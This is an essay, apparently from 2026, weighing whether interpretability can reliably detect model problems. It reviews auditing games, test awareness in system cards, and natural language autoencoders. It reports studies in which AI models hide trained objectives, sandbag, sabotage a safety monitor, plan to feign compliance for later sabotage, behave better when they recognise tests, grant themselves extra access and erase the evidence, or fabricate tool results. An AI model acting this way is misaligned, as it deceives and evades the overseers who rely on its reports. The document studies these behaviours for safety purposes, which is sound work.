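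Potts is right about access, but calling trained networks "built" supports the argument less than it seems to, because they are, as Olah says, more grown than built. Nanda, who also compares the field to biology, accepts all the advantages of access but still doesn't expect researchers to come close to full understanding. Biology's example suggests that interpretability can produce useful partial knowledge, which is enough for many diagnoses, but gives little reason to expect guarantees.

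### Can an explanation be short enough?

Hendrycks and Hiscott's second argument is about compression. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but researchers want a detailed account of the model that is short enough for a person to grasp, ideally within short-term memory. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could capture the model's behaviour in a kilobyte, about a paragraph. If someone could, the model itself could probably be far smaller.

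Going from a terabyte to a kilobyte means compressing the model a billionfold, which is daunting. Even a thousandfold compression would leave a gigabyte, which as text is well over 100 million words. But people can use an explanation without holding all of it in their heads. Researchers could search a very large one for the parts that bear on their question, perhaps with the help of other models.

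A mathematical result from May 2026 makes part of the argument precise. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that a short, completely faithful explanation can't exist for an AI system that performs well in a complex enough environment. In simplified form, their inequality is

$$L+S\gtrsim \mathbb{E}\,[\,C(Y\mid X)\,]$$

*L* is the length of the explanation, and *S* measures how improbable the correct outputs are under the model, on average, so a good model has a low *S*. *C*(*Y*|*X*) is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output *Y* from the input *X*, and 𝔼 is the average over many cases. The sign ≳ allows for comparatively small error terms.

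A completely faithful explanation of a good model has to be long if the model's task is complex. Such an explanation lets someone calculate how likely the model is to give each possible output, and they can use those probabilities to compress a likely output into very few bits. The explanation and those bits are together enough to reproduce the output, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that produces it. For a complex task, that program is long. A good model makes the correct output likely, so the bits are few and the explanation must account for most of the length.

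For chatbots, though, this limit is weak. A program can produce an answer by storing the text and printing it, so *C*(*Y*|*X*) can't be much greater than the answer's length. If a chatbot's answers run to a page, the inequality can rule out only explanations shorter than about a page. This gives some support to the claim that a paragraph is too short, but it doesn't show that a faithful explanation would take terabytes.

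Suzuki and Wang recommend that researchers keep trying to explain models, but only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. They also recommend designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations are always incomplete. These recommendations fit Amodei's aim of diagnosis better than they fit full reverse-engineering.

Other researchers treat compression as the aim of an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes measuring progress by how short an explanation can become while staying faithful to the model. But a short formula can be harder to understand than a long description, and the paper acknowledges that its measure, which assumes unlimited computing power, is a poor guide to what people can follow.

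The most troubling part of the compression argument is that a summary of a model that is right nearly all the time could omit a situation in which the model behaves dangerously. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and that risks often arise in such cases. Explaining only the important parts doesn't solve this problem unless researchers know in advance which parts are important.

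### The track record

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from experience. They list five lines of work that caused excitement and then disappointed:

- Feature visualisation, from 2015, looked for the images or patterns that activate a neuron. Many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of a model's layers to random values.
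- In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in the language model BERT. The pattern vanished when they used a different dataset.
- In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The components did worse after a slight change in the task's format.
- Sparse autoencoders, which DeepMind had just made a lower priority, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

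They conclude from this that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that resources should shrink. The list shows that a persuasive picture of a model's insides can be wrong, but it is weaker evidence against mechanistic interpretability. Saliency maps are meant to explain single decisions by highlighting parts of the input, not to work out a model's mechanisms. The list also leaves out the circuit-tracing papers of March 2025 and the auditing game, the recent results on which Amodei based much of his optimism. The field is also small, with fewer than 150 full-time researchers by Goodfire's guess in 2025, most of whom had worked in it for only a few years.

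Potts replies with a list of successes. In 2013 two researchers developed a way to see what image classifiers respond to, and used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another family of language models. These are good answers to the claim that interpretability produces nothing useful, but they improved performance, not safety.

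In August 2025 Potts conceded that he still had no safety success story to point to. His example was GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, which had begun to flatter its users extremely that spring. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody first detected it by analysing the model's internals. Anthropic's later use of steering in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer to what he wanted, though the researchers had only a very partial understanding of the model.

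Potts also says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to expose its weaknesses. He would make a serious long-term investment in interpretability too, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise. Nanda's advice is similar, though Potts is much more enthusiastic about the field.

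### Working from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but to start with patterns across many neurons instead of building up from single neurons and circuits. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which named this approach, calls it "top-down transparency" and deliberately sets lower-level mechanisms aside. In a typical case, researchers find a direction for honesty that they can use both to probe a model and to steer it. Hendrycks has a stake in this approach, since he and his colleagues have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack.

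Top-down work counts as interpretability in the broad sense, as long as researchers use it to explain a model's behaviour and not only to change it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) treats bottom-up and top-down work as two ways of understanding a network, and Hendrycks and Hiscott write of "top-down interpretability". By the narrower standard in *Evaluating Explanations*, a mechanistic explanation has to trace causes through the structures inside a model, which finding an honesty direction doesn't do by itself. The disagreement with Amodei is therefore partly about how to divide effort within one field. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that his MRI comparison favours their approach, because a brain scan shows which regions are active but can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron.

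Hendrycks and Hiscott support the top-down approach by observing that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers. This suggests that single components matter less than how they work together. In an unreviewed comment, a reader of their article reported a similar result from a small Llama model. Of 15 features at one layer, 13 had almost no effect when removed one at a time, but three clusters of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the strongest single feature. The reader found the clusters with a sparse autoencoder, which is a bottom-up tool, so the two approaches may overlap more than the argument implies.

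The objections to reliability also apply to top-down methods. A single direction for honesty is a far more compressed description than a circuit, so it is at least as likely to miss unusual cases. Like any probe, it also depends on labelled examples, and those of strategic deception are scarce and doubtful. When a reader asked Nanda whether representation engineering changed his forecast, he said that he had already taken it into account and that he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99 per cent confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models.

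Bottom-up tools keep an advantage for problems that developers haven't thought of, because developers can't build a dataset for those in advance. Nanda's team found sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody was looking for, but did better with a purpose-built dataset when they already had a clear target.

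## The 2027 goal and the evidence on whether Anthropic will meet it

Amodei says Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but he doesn't say how anyone would check whether the company had met it.

### What the goal leaves open

"Reliably" might mean that a tool catches a problem nearly every time, that it rarely raises a false alarm, or both. Amodei gives no figure for either. "Most" might refer to kinds of problem or to individual cases. If flattery is far more common than sabotage, a tool that catches all flattery but no sabotage still detects most cases.

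The word "problems" is just as vague. Amodei wants his "MRI for AI" to reveal a wide range of them, but he doesn't say that the 2027 goal has the same scope. He also doesn't say whether meeting the goal requires a tool to discover problems nobody suspects or only to confirm suspected ones, which is much easier.

The deadline is also unclear. Strictly, "by 2027" means before 2027 begins, or by 31 December 2026. But people often use the phrase to mean some time during the year, which would give Anthropic until 31 December 2027.

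The full MRI is a harder target than the 2027 goal because it has to work on "even very advanced AI". The 2027 goal presumably covers fewer kinds of problem or less capable models. Amodei's bet on having the MRI by 2035 could therefore still prove correct even if Anthropic misses the 2027 goal.

### What a clean scan is worth

A hypothetical example shows why the missing figures matter. Suppose one model in ten has a serious problem, and a scan detects it in 90 per cent of the models that have it but wrongly flags 5 per cent of those that don't.

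Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the problem, and the scan flags 90 of them and misses 10. Of the 900 sound models, it flags 45 and passes 855. In all, 865 models pass, and 10 of those have the problem, or about 1.2 per cent. In general,

$$P(\text{problem}\mid\text{clean scan})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

where *p* is the chance of a problem before the scan, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the rate of false alarms.

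If the models hide the problem and the detection rate falls to 30 per cent, the scan misses 70 of the 100 faulty models. In that case 925 models pass, and about 7.6 per cent of them have the problem, down from 10 per cent before the scan. A developer who still believed in the 90 per cent detection rate would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of more than six.

An average detection rate can obscure this. Suppose one problem in ten is hidden, and a scan detects 30 per cent of hidden problems and 95 per cent of the rest. It would detect 88.5 per cent of all problems, which easily counts as "most", but hidden problems would make up about 61 per cent of those it missed.

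To use the formula for a real scan, a developer needs a detection rate measured on models that have problems, including models that hide them, and a false-alarm rate measured on models that don't have problems. Nobody knows for certain which ordinary models have problems, so researchers plant the problems themselves.

### The auditing game of March 2025

Anthropic ran a test of this kind the month before the essay. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way training scores a model's answers, and then trained it to keep this objective secret. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Amodei cites this auditing game in the essay.

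Three of the four teams succeeded, but four is a very small sample. If the teams were a random selection of auditors, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for their success rate would run from 19 to 99 per cent. They also all examined the same model with the same flaw. A team that used interpretability tools alongside other methods might have found the objective without them. The researchers couldn't test this by having the same teams repeat the game without the tools, because the teams would already know the answer.

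AI agents can replay the game because they start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave the same game to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model.

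A single agent won 13 per cent of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When the team ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. The team found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. This is good evidence that interpretability helps, at least with this one planted problem. But a 42 per cent success rate isn't reliable detection, and the team developed and tested the agent on the same game, which may have inflated the result.

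The team also built an agent that only talks to a model, in hundreds of parallel conversations. It found seven of the ten behaviours planted in other test models, though a person had to read through many transcripts to pick out the real problems. The two agents had different targets, so their scores can't be compared directly. Still, the result raised the question of how much interpretability adds to a thorough search of what a model says.

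### Simpler tools on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tested this on a much larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open model. These included flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and hard-coding the answers to software tests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess to it, and made one model for each combination, 56 in all.

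An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then tried to identify the behaviour planted in each model. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The team ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool.

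With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools also worked only with text. In each, another AI model wrote many varied prompts for the target. The agent succeeded 58.0 per cent of the time when the target continued these prompts as plain text, 53.2 per cent when it wrote the user's next message instead of its own, and 51.6 per cent when it carried on from an opening the tool had written for it. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these methods did no better than chat.

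The team also tried five interpretability tools. Two steered the model, one towards honesty and the other towards confession. The other three were sparse autoencoders; the logit lens, which shows the words a model would predict if its computation stopped partway through; and "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

These tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had only the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the agent did between three and four percentage points worse with the tools than with chat alone. Anthropic wrote in its March 2026 summary that interpretability tools can help, "but primarily on easier targets". A detection rate measured on easy targets would therefore have been misleading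 for harder ones, as in the invented example.

One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder helped because features related to AI governance prompted the agent to ask about policy. But with each of two text-only tools, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and no interpretability tool helped the agent find this. A text-only tool revealed it by having the model write the user's messages, which produced invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

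Some of the problems came from the investigator agent. When it examined a model that hard-coded test answers, the autoencoder identified features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty led models to report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. Its success rate with steering fell to 22.3 per cent.

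A stronger agent might use the same evidence better. The readings from every tool except steering also came from 50 generic prompts, which may not have triggered behaviours that appear only in particular situations. However, the planted behaviours may have been easier to find than problems that arise in ordinary training, because narrow extra training leaves unusually clear traces in a model's activations.

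Simpler methods did better than interpretability in the broadest of these tests, but they are not always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which some models were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. Auditors who could only query the models failed to identify which ones were sandbagging.

### Catching saboteurs by what they do

Anthropic uses its audits to assess risk as well as for research. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Part of the evidence was that audits before release had not found such behaviour. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the audits were to detect sabotage.

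Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested this with a blind game in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with internal knowledge of Anthropic and trained three variants to sabotage the company's work. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one variant fixed the crash by making the monitor's deception-detection functions return empty results. The team added two models with no such training and gave all five to an auditor who didn't know which was which.

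The audit relied on the models' behaviour. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to review the results. He correctly judged which of the five models were saboteurs, giving each saboteur a probability above 97 per cent and each of the others a probability below 50 per cent.

The automated agent alone would have caught one of the three. It had flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts from the other two, but lost that evidence when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of transcripts. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

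This was an easy test because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. One of them wrote out its scheming when a supposed employee pressed it to release another AI model without permission. It wrote that refusing might build trust and win it more freedom for "actual sabotage" later, considered whether the request was real or a test, and then refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have marked it as good behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues suggest future tests with saboteurs that recognise an audit and behave well while it lasts.

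### When a model recognises a test

By then, Anthropic had already seen a milder form of the problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, before releasing it in autumn 2025. The model often recognised when researchers were testing it, according to Fortune's (2025) report on the system card. Particle.news' *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 Often Spots Its Own Tests, Raising Evaluation Questions* reported signs of this evaluation awareness in roughly 13 per cent of automated test transcripts, including remarks such as "I think you're testing me". Apollo Research tested the model independently and cautioned that its low rates of deception might be partly due to this awareness.

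Interpretability might do this job better than a behavioural test, since the reliability of the behavioural test is in doubt. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a long section on the model's internals. A participant in the online discussion *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment* counted 26 pages in that section, out of 65 on alignment.

Anthropic's researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations at different stages of training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger. These features were active when the model read a series of fictional emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed such features and reran the tests, the model mentioned tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more.

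The rise in misbehaviour suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. But a feature for suspicious content may also help a model notice a fraudulent email, so suppressing it could make the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. The experiment still gave Anthropic evidence that it could not have got from the model's answers alone, and it examined a model that people were about to use, not one with a planted flaw. Few results published since the essay come closer to what Amodei had in mind.

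In the same discussion, one participant argued that evaluation awareness wasn't the main reason for the good results, because some tests were indistinguishable from real use. Another replied that this was weak evidence, since a scheming model would usually misbehave only very rarely, when confident of getting away with it. The reply is fair, and it also applies to the suppression experiment, which can only reveal misbehaviour that the chosen tests would provoke.

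Later system cards continued this work. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, as its most capable to date. According to *Overview*, an independent summary of its system card, the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of the transcripts from the behavioural audit. *White-Box Interpretability*, a companion to the summary, reports that when researchers steered the model with directions for emotions, positive emotions made destructive actions more common and negative ones made them less common.

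Written mentions of evaluation almost disappeared with Claude Opus 4.7, appearing in fewer than 1 per cent of transcripts in the basic behavioural audit, according to AllThings.How. But when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, deception increased more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic said this needed further work and released the model without fully resolving it.

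The figures of 13, 29 and under 1 per cent don't form a trend, because the scenarios and counting methods differed. The difference between Opus 4.7's transcripts and its internals is more informative. Someone reading only the transcripts would have concluded that evaluation awareness was no longer a concern, but the experiment on the model's internals suggested that it mattered more than before.

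The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 showed that the problem persisted. Anthropic wrote that rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded were "significant, and not always verbalized", as they had been for Opus 4.8 in May. It also reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware, while taking these actions, that they were transgressive. The actions were visible without interpretability, but the analyses helped distinguish misconduct from mistakes.

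Outsiders have questioned how far such findings support the cards' overall conclusions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It also points out that most of the AI evaluators belong to the same model family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique argues that some of the card's conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

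Anthropic became less confident over the summer. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it referred to its "increased uncertainty", which it attributed to incidents involving models in cybersecurity evaluations, not to anything a scan had found.

### Explanations in plain English

Several of the 2026 audits used a new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences, so nobody has to label features afterwards.

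An NLA consists of two language models. The verbaliser takes an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing a copy *ĥ*. Researchers train the two together to make the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² as small as possible. If the description leaves out something important, the copy will be poor, so the verbaliser learns to include it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the usual score, the fraction of variance explained:

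$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\sum\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 1 means the copies are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the average every time. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the inventors, Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, found the descriptions readable and informative for three Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

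The score measures how good the copy is, not whether the description is true. A description can contain a false statement without making the copy worse. The verbaliser could even score well by repeating the text the model had just read, which would give an auditor no new information.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes two uses of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in Anthropic's audits. In the first, an early version of Mythos Preview devised a way to give itself more access to a computer system than it was allowed, then removed the evidence. The NLA described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. In the second, during the training of Opus 4.8, researchers used NLAs to find cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one.

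The Opus 4.8 cases matter more for the 2027 goal than the Mythos cleanup. A transcript could show the cleanup, and the NLA added evidence of intent. In the Opus 4.8 cases, the reasoning about a grader did not appear in the model's text, so nobody could have found it by reading the text, and there is no text to confirm that the NLA was right.

How far it can be trusted therefore matters in practice. Bazzani, an Anthropic fellow, and Mossing, who works at Anthropic, built tests with known answers for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

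Some of the tests look for knowledge that the model has but can't report. The model read essays in English and had to name the writer's native language, or read old prose and say when it was written. It was more accurate when it read the NLA's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, for almost every one of 32 ways of asking. So the descriptions do bring out things that the model knows and doesn't say. (Opus 4.8 was much better at these questions from the text alone, so the same test would show less on a stronger model.)

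Another test checks whether the NLA's description shows why a model made a mistake. The researchers give Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, and then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If Qwen gets that question wrong, they remove the square and ask again. If its answer changes, the square had misled it. A language model acting as judge then reads the NLA's description of Qwen's activations at the last square and decides whether the square misled Qwen.

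Scores on this test improved early in the NLA's training and then stopped improving, whatever changes Bazzani and Mossing made to the method. They suspect that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite another 2026 study in which several tools that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

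That is a serious limitation, because auditors need to know what a model would do if it didn't think it was being tested, and reading its activations may not tell them. A more direct approach is to suppress the model's awareness of the test and run it again, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

More training isn't a simple solution either. Results on every test improved over the first 100 rounds, but some then got worse while the copies of the activations kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing think further training may replace details useful to an auditor with details that improve the copies.

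They had more success reducing false claims. In a short final stage of training, a judge rewarded true statements and penalised false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

Another obstacle is that running an NLA on every word of a long transcript takes too much compute. Averaging the activations over a stretch of text requires fewer descriptions, but whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread across the text. In one set of tests, Qwen couldn't complete a clerical task because a tool was broken, so it made up the result without disclosing that it had. Signs of this appeared throughout the false passage, and moderate averaging helped. In another set, versions of the model were keeping a secret word, which showed up in the NLA's descriptions mainly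 at the start of the model's reply, so averaging diluted the signal. An auditor looking for an unknown problem doesn't know in advance whether the signs of it will be spread out or concentrated.

Developers who use NLAs to guide training as well as for the final audit also run into Amodei's warning about held-out tests.

### The roadmap's alignment goal

In February 2026, Anthropic began keeping a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, most of them with dates. One goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", had a target date of 1 October 2026 and concerned the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic promised systematic "alignment assessments" that would incorporate findings from its interpretability research. It would test its methods in exercises with intentionally misaligned models and publish the findings in system cards or in Risk Reports,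 its periodic assessments of the danger from its models.

On 19 October, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, with evidence from it "in all recent system cards". It said it had also used deliberately misaligned models to challenge its arguments that its models were safe, though "not as extensively as we had intended". It had stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It then retired the goal "in its current form" while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

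The roadmap goal was to use interpretability in Anthropic's assessments, which the company can do even if the tools miss most problems. Amodei's goal in the essay is about how well the tools work, so retiring the roadmap goal doesn't mean that Anthropic has abandoned his. Still, Anthropic fell short on the part of the roadmap that matters most for 2027, the tests on deliberately misaligned models, which are the main way to find out how many problems the tools miss.

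Anthropic is close to meeting the essay's goal if the goal is read generously. Interpretability has helped it find or explain several kinds of problem in models it was about to release, including some that left no trace in the text. If the goal requires tools that catch most problems most of the time, including those a model hides, the published tests suggest that Anthropic is not close. Three of the four human teams won the original auditing game, but four teams are too few to establish reliability, and the AI agents that replayed it won at most 42 per cent of the time. On the hardest of the 56 Llama models, no tool of any kind raised the agent's success rate by more than about two percentage points.

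In the same October update, Anthropic reported on a goal that could be checked. It had promised an automated system that would be better at attacking its safeguards than the people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It ran the system against three generations of its safeguards, using the same eight questions it had given the bounty hunters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other, so Anthropic declared the goal complete. The update gives no comparable figure for interpretability.

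## The commercial argument: interpretability as a competitive advantage

Amodei also gave rival companies a business reason to do the research. He wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions. He added that competitors who did not want this to happen should invest more in interpretability too.

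This threat is unusual because Amodei would have been pleased to see rivals catch up. It works only if interpretability produces explanations that customers trust and will pay for, and if rivals lose business as a result or expect to. Those rivals then have to respond with interpretability research of their own, not just with a lower price or a better model.

### Would a circuit trace explain a refused loan?

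Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessment, where he calls the opacity of AI models "literally a legal blocker". VentureBeat, a technology news site, took up the point in June 2025 with the hypothetical example of a bank using interpretability to tell a customer why it had refused a loan.

The legal duties are narrower than this suggests. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a rejected applicant to the specific main reasons for the decision. According to the official commentary, these must be factors the lender actually considered, but the lender can give a reason such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

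In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

A circuit trace is close to a detailed description of every step, so it would not satisfy either duty by itself. Someone would still have to turn the trace into a few plain reasons.

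A trace could be more useful for checking whether the reasons are true. A language model can write a fluent justification that has little to do with how it reached its decision. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. Their trace instead showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. A lender that passed on a model's own explanation for a refusal could unknowingly give a false reason.

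At its 2025 speed, however, the method was far too slow for this. If a trace takes an expert three hours, a lender that refuses 1,000 applicants a month needs 3,000 hours of expert work a month, or about 19 full-time staff. A loan file is also far longer than the prompts in those experiments. The method did not produce a satisfying explanation for most of those prompts, and a lender must give reasons to everyone it turns down.

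Lenders have cheaper options. They can use a language model to extract figures from an applicant's documents, then make the decision with a simple scoring formula that staff can read. They can also change one fact in an application and run the model again to see whether the answer changes. The European court suggested telling people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Lenders can do all this without looking inside the language model, so its opacity is less of a legal barrier than Amodei implies.

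### What customers have paid for

Companies already sell AI for lending on grounds other than interpretability. Taktile's software lets banks and insurers use AI agents for tasks such as deciding on business loans, according to The Paypers' *Taktile Closes USD 110 mln Series C Led by Goldman Sachs*. Taktile says a bank's staff can monitor and control what the agents decide. Its research arm concluded in December 2025 that AI models could reliably handle high-stakes decisions once reserved for human experts. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and the rules for business loans and mortgages differ. Still, it raised $110 million by promising regulated firms oversight and reliability, with no mention of reading a model's activations.

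Sayash Kapoor, an AI safety researcher at Princeton University, told VentureBeat that interpretability is valuable but "neither necessary nor sufficient" to make models behave safely. Many effective safeguards, such as filtering a model's answers, don't require examining its internal workings. He also warned against assuming that people can't use or regulate a system responsibly until they fully understand it, since people judge most technologies by whether they work reliably in real conditions.

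As far as the public knows, Anthropic has not sold a product or won a contract on the strength of interpretability. VentureBeat argued that the research could give companies an edge and lower the cost of debugging and auditing AI systems, but its examples of business uses were hypothetical.

Anthropic's commercial success has simpler explanations than interpretability. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put the company ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, and credited this largely to its early focus on business customers. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares to the public. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a passage saying that people who try Claude for themselves "become advocates within their organizations". The article also reports that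 two business clients account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. They are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, and neither has an obvious need for AI that can explain loan decisions.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, drew ten main points from the filing, and interpretability isn't among them. He attributes Anthropic's revenue growth of "only" 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models compared less well with those of its rivals. If customers switch because of model quality, a company that loses them has more reason to improve its models than to study their internals.

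Interpretability may earn Anthropic money indirectly. The company's system cards report what researchers found inside each model, which may reassure cautious customers. But outsiders can't separate this effect from that of Anthropic's broader reputation for safety.

Rivals might also act on the threat before they lose any sales, though their private reasons are hard to know. The clearest public clue is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which reports that documented work on safety and alignment at the company rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, and that growth picked up significantly after its response to the Hugging Face incident. That looks more like alarm about its own models than fear of losing sales to Anthropic, and the figure covers all safety work, not just interpretability.

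### Goodfire and the market for interpretability

Better evidence of demand comes from the start-up Goodfire. On 18 April 2025, six days before the essay was published, SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reported that the company had raised money to expand its research and develop Ember, a platform for inspecting and changing what happens inside AI models. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among several investors in the round, which Menlo Ventures led, but doesn't give Anthropic's share.

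In the announcement, Amodei calls mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. In his essay, he mentions that Anthropic is investing in interpretability start-ups, and he thanks Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, for comments on a draft. He was therefore urging others to invest in a field where Anthropic already had a financial stake, which gave him a commercial reason to make his argument but doesn't make it wrong.

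Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* doesn't list Anthropic among the investors, although the list ends with "and others". The round brought Goodfire's total funding to $209 million, according to a Bloomberg headline carried by the newsletter Ben's Bites. Investors evidently expect a market, but Goodfire didn't disclose what its customers pay in either of its announcements.

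Much of the work Goodfire describes is scientific. Patrick Hsu, co-founder of the Arc Institute, says its tools extracted new biological concepts from Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Goodfire also studied a model that the company Prima Mente built from epigenetic data, which record chemical changes that affect how genes work. It says this revealed a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. Amodei had anticipated this use in the essay, writing that AI predicts DNA and protein data well but often teaches biologists little. Goodfire also names the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners.

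These partners want to learn what a model knows or to improve it. That is a real commercial use, but it differs from explaining decisions, which was the use in Amodei's threat, and from detecting deception. A rival that pursued this revenue might therefore do a lot of interpretability research without getting much closer to an "MRI for AI".

Some of the commercial work uses interpretability in training, a practice Amodei advised developers to be wary of in production models. Goodfire says it halved a language model's hallucinations, or confident false statements, this way. The danger that a model merely learns to evade the detector is smaller for hallucinations than for deception, since people can check many facts independently. But Goodfire looks for partners that build "high-stakes or frontier systems", where Amodei wanted the most caution. Customers who pay for a better model will also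 usually want tools to change it as well as inspect it.

### What Anthropic spent

Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability. The nearest public figure is for safety work and dates from September 2026, when Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies disclose, among other things, how they divide their computing power. In a sample week, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12 per cent.

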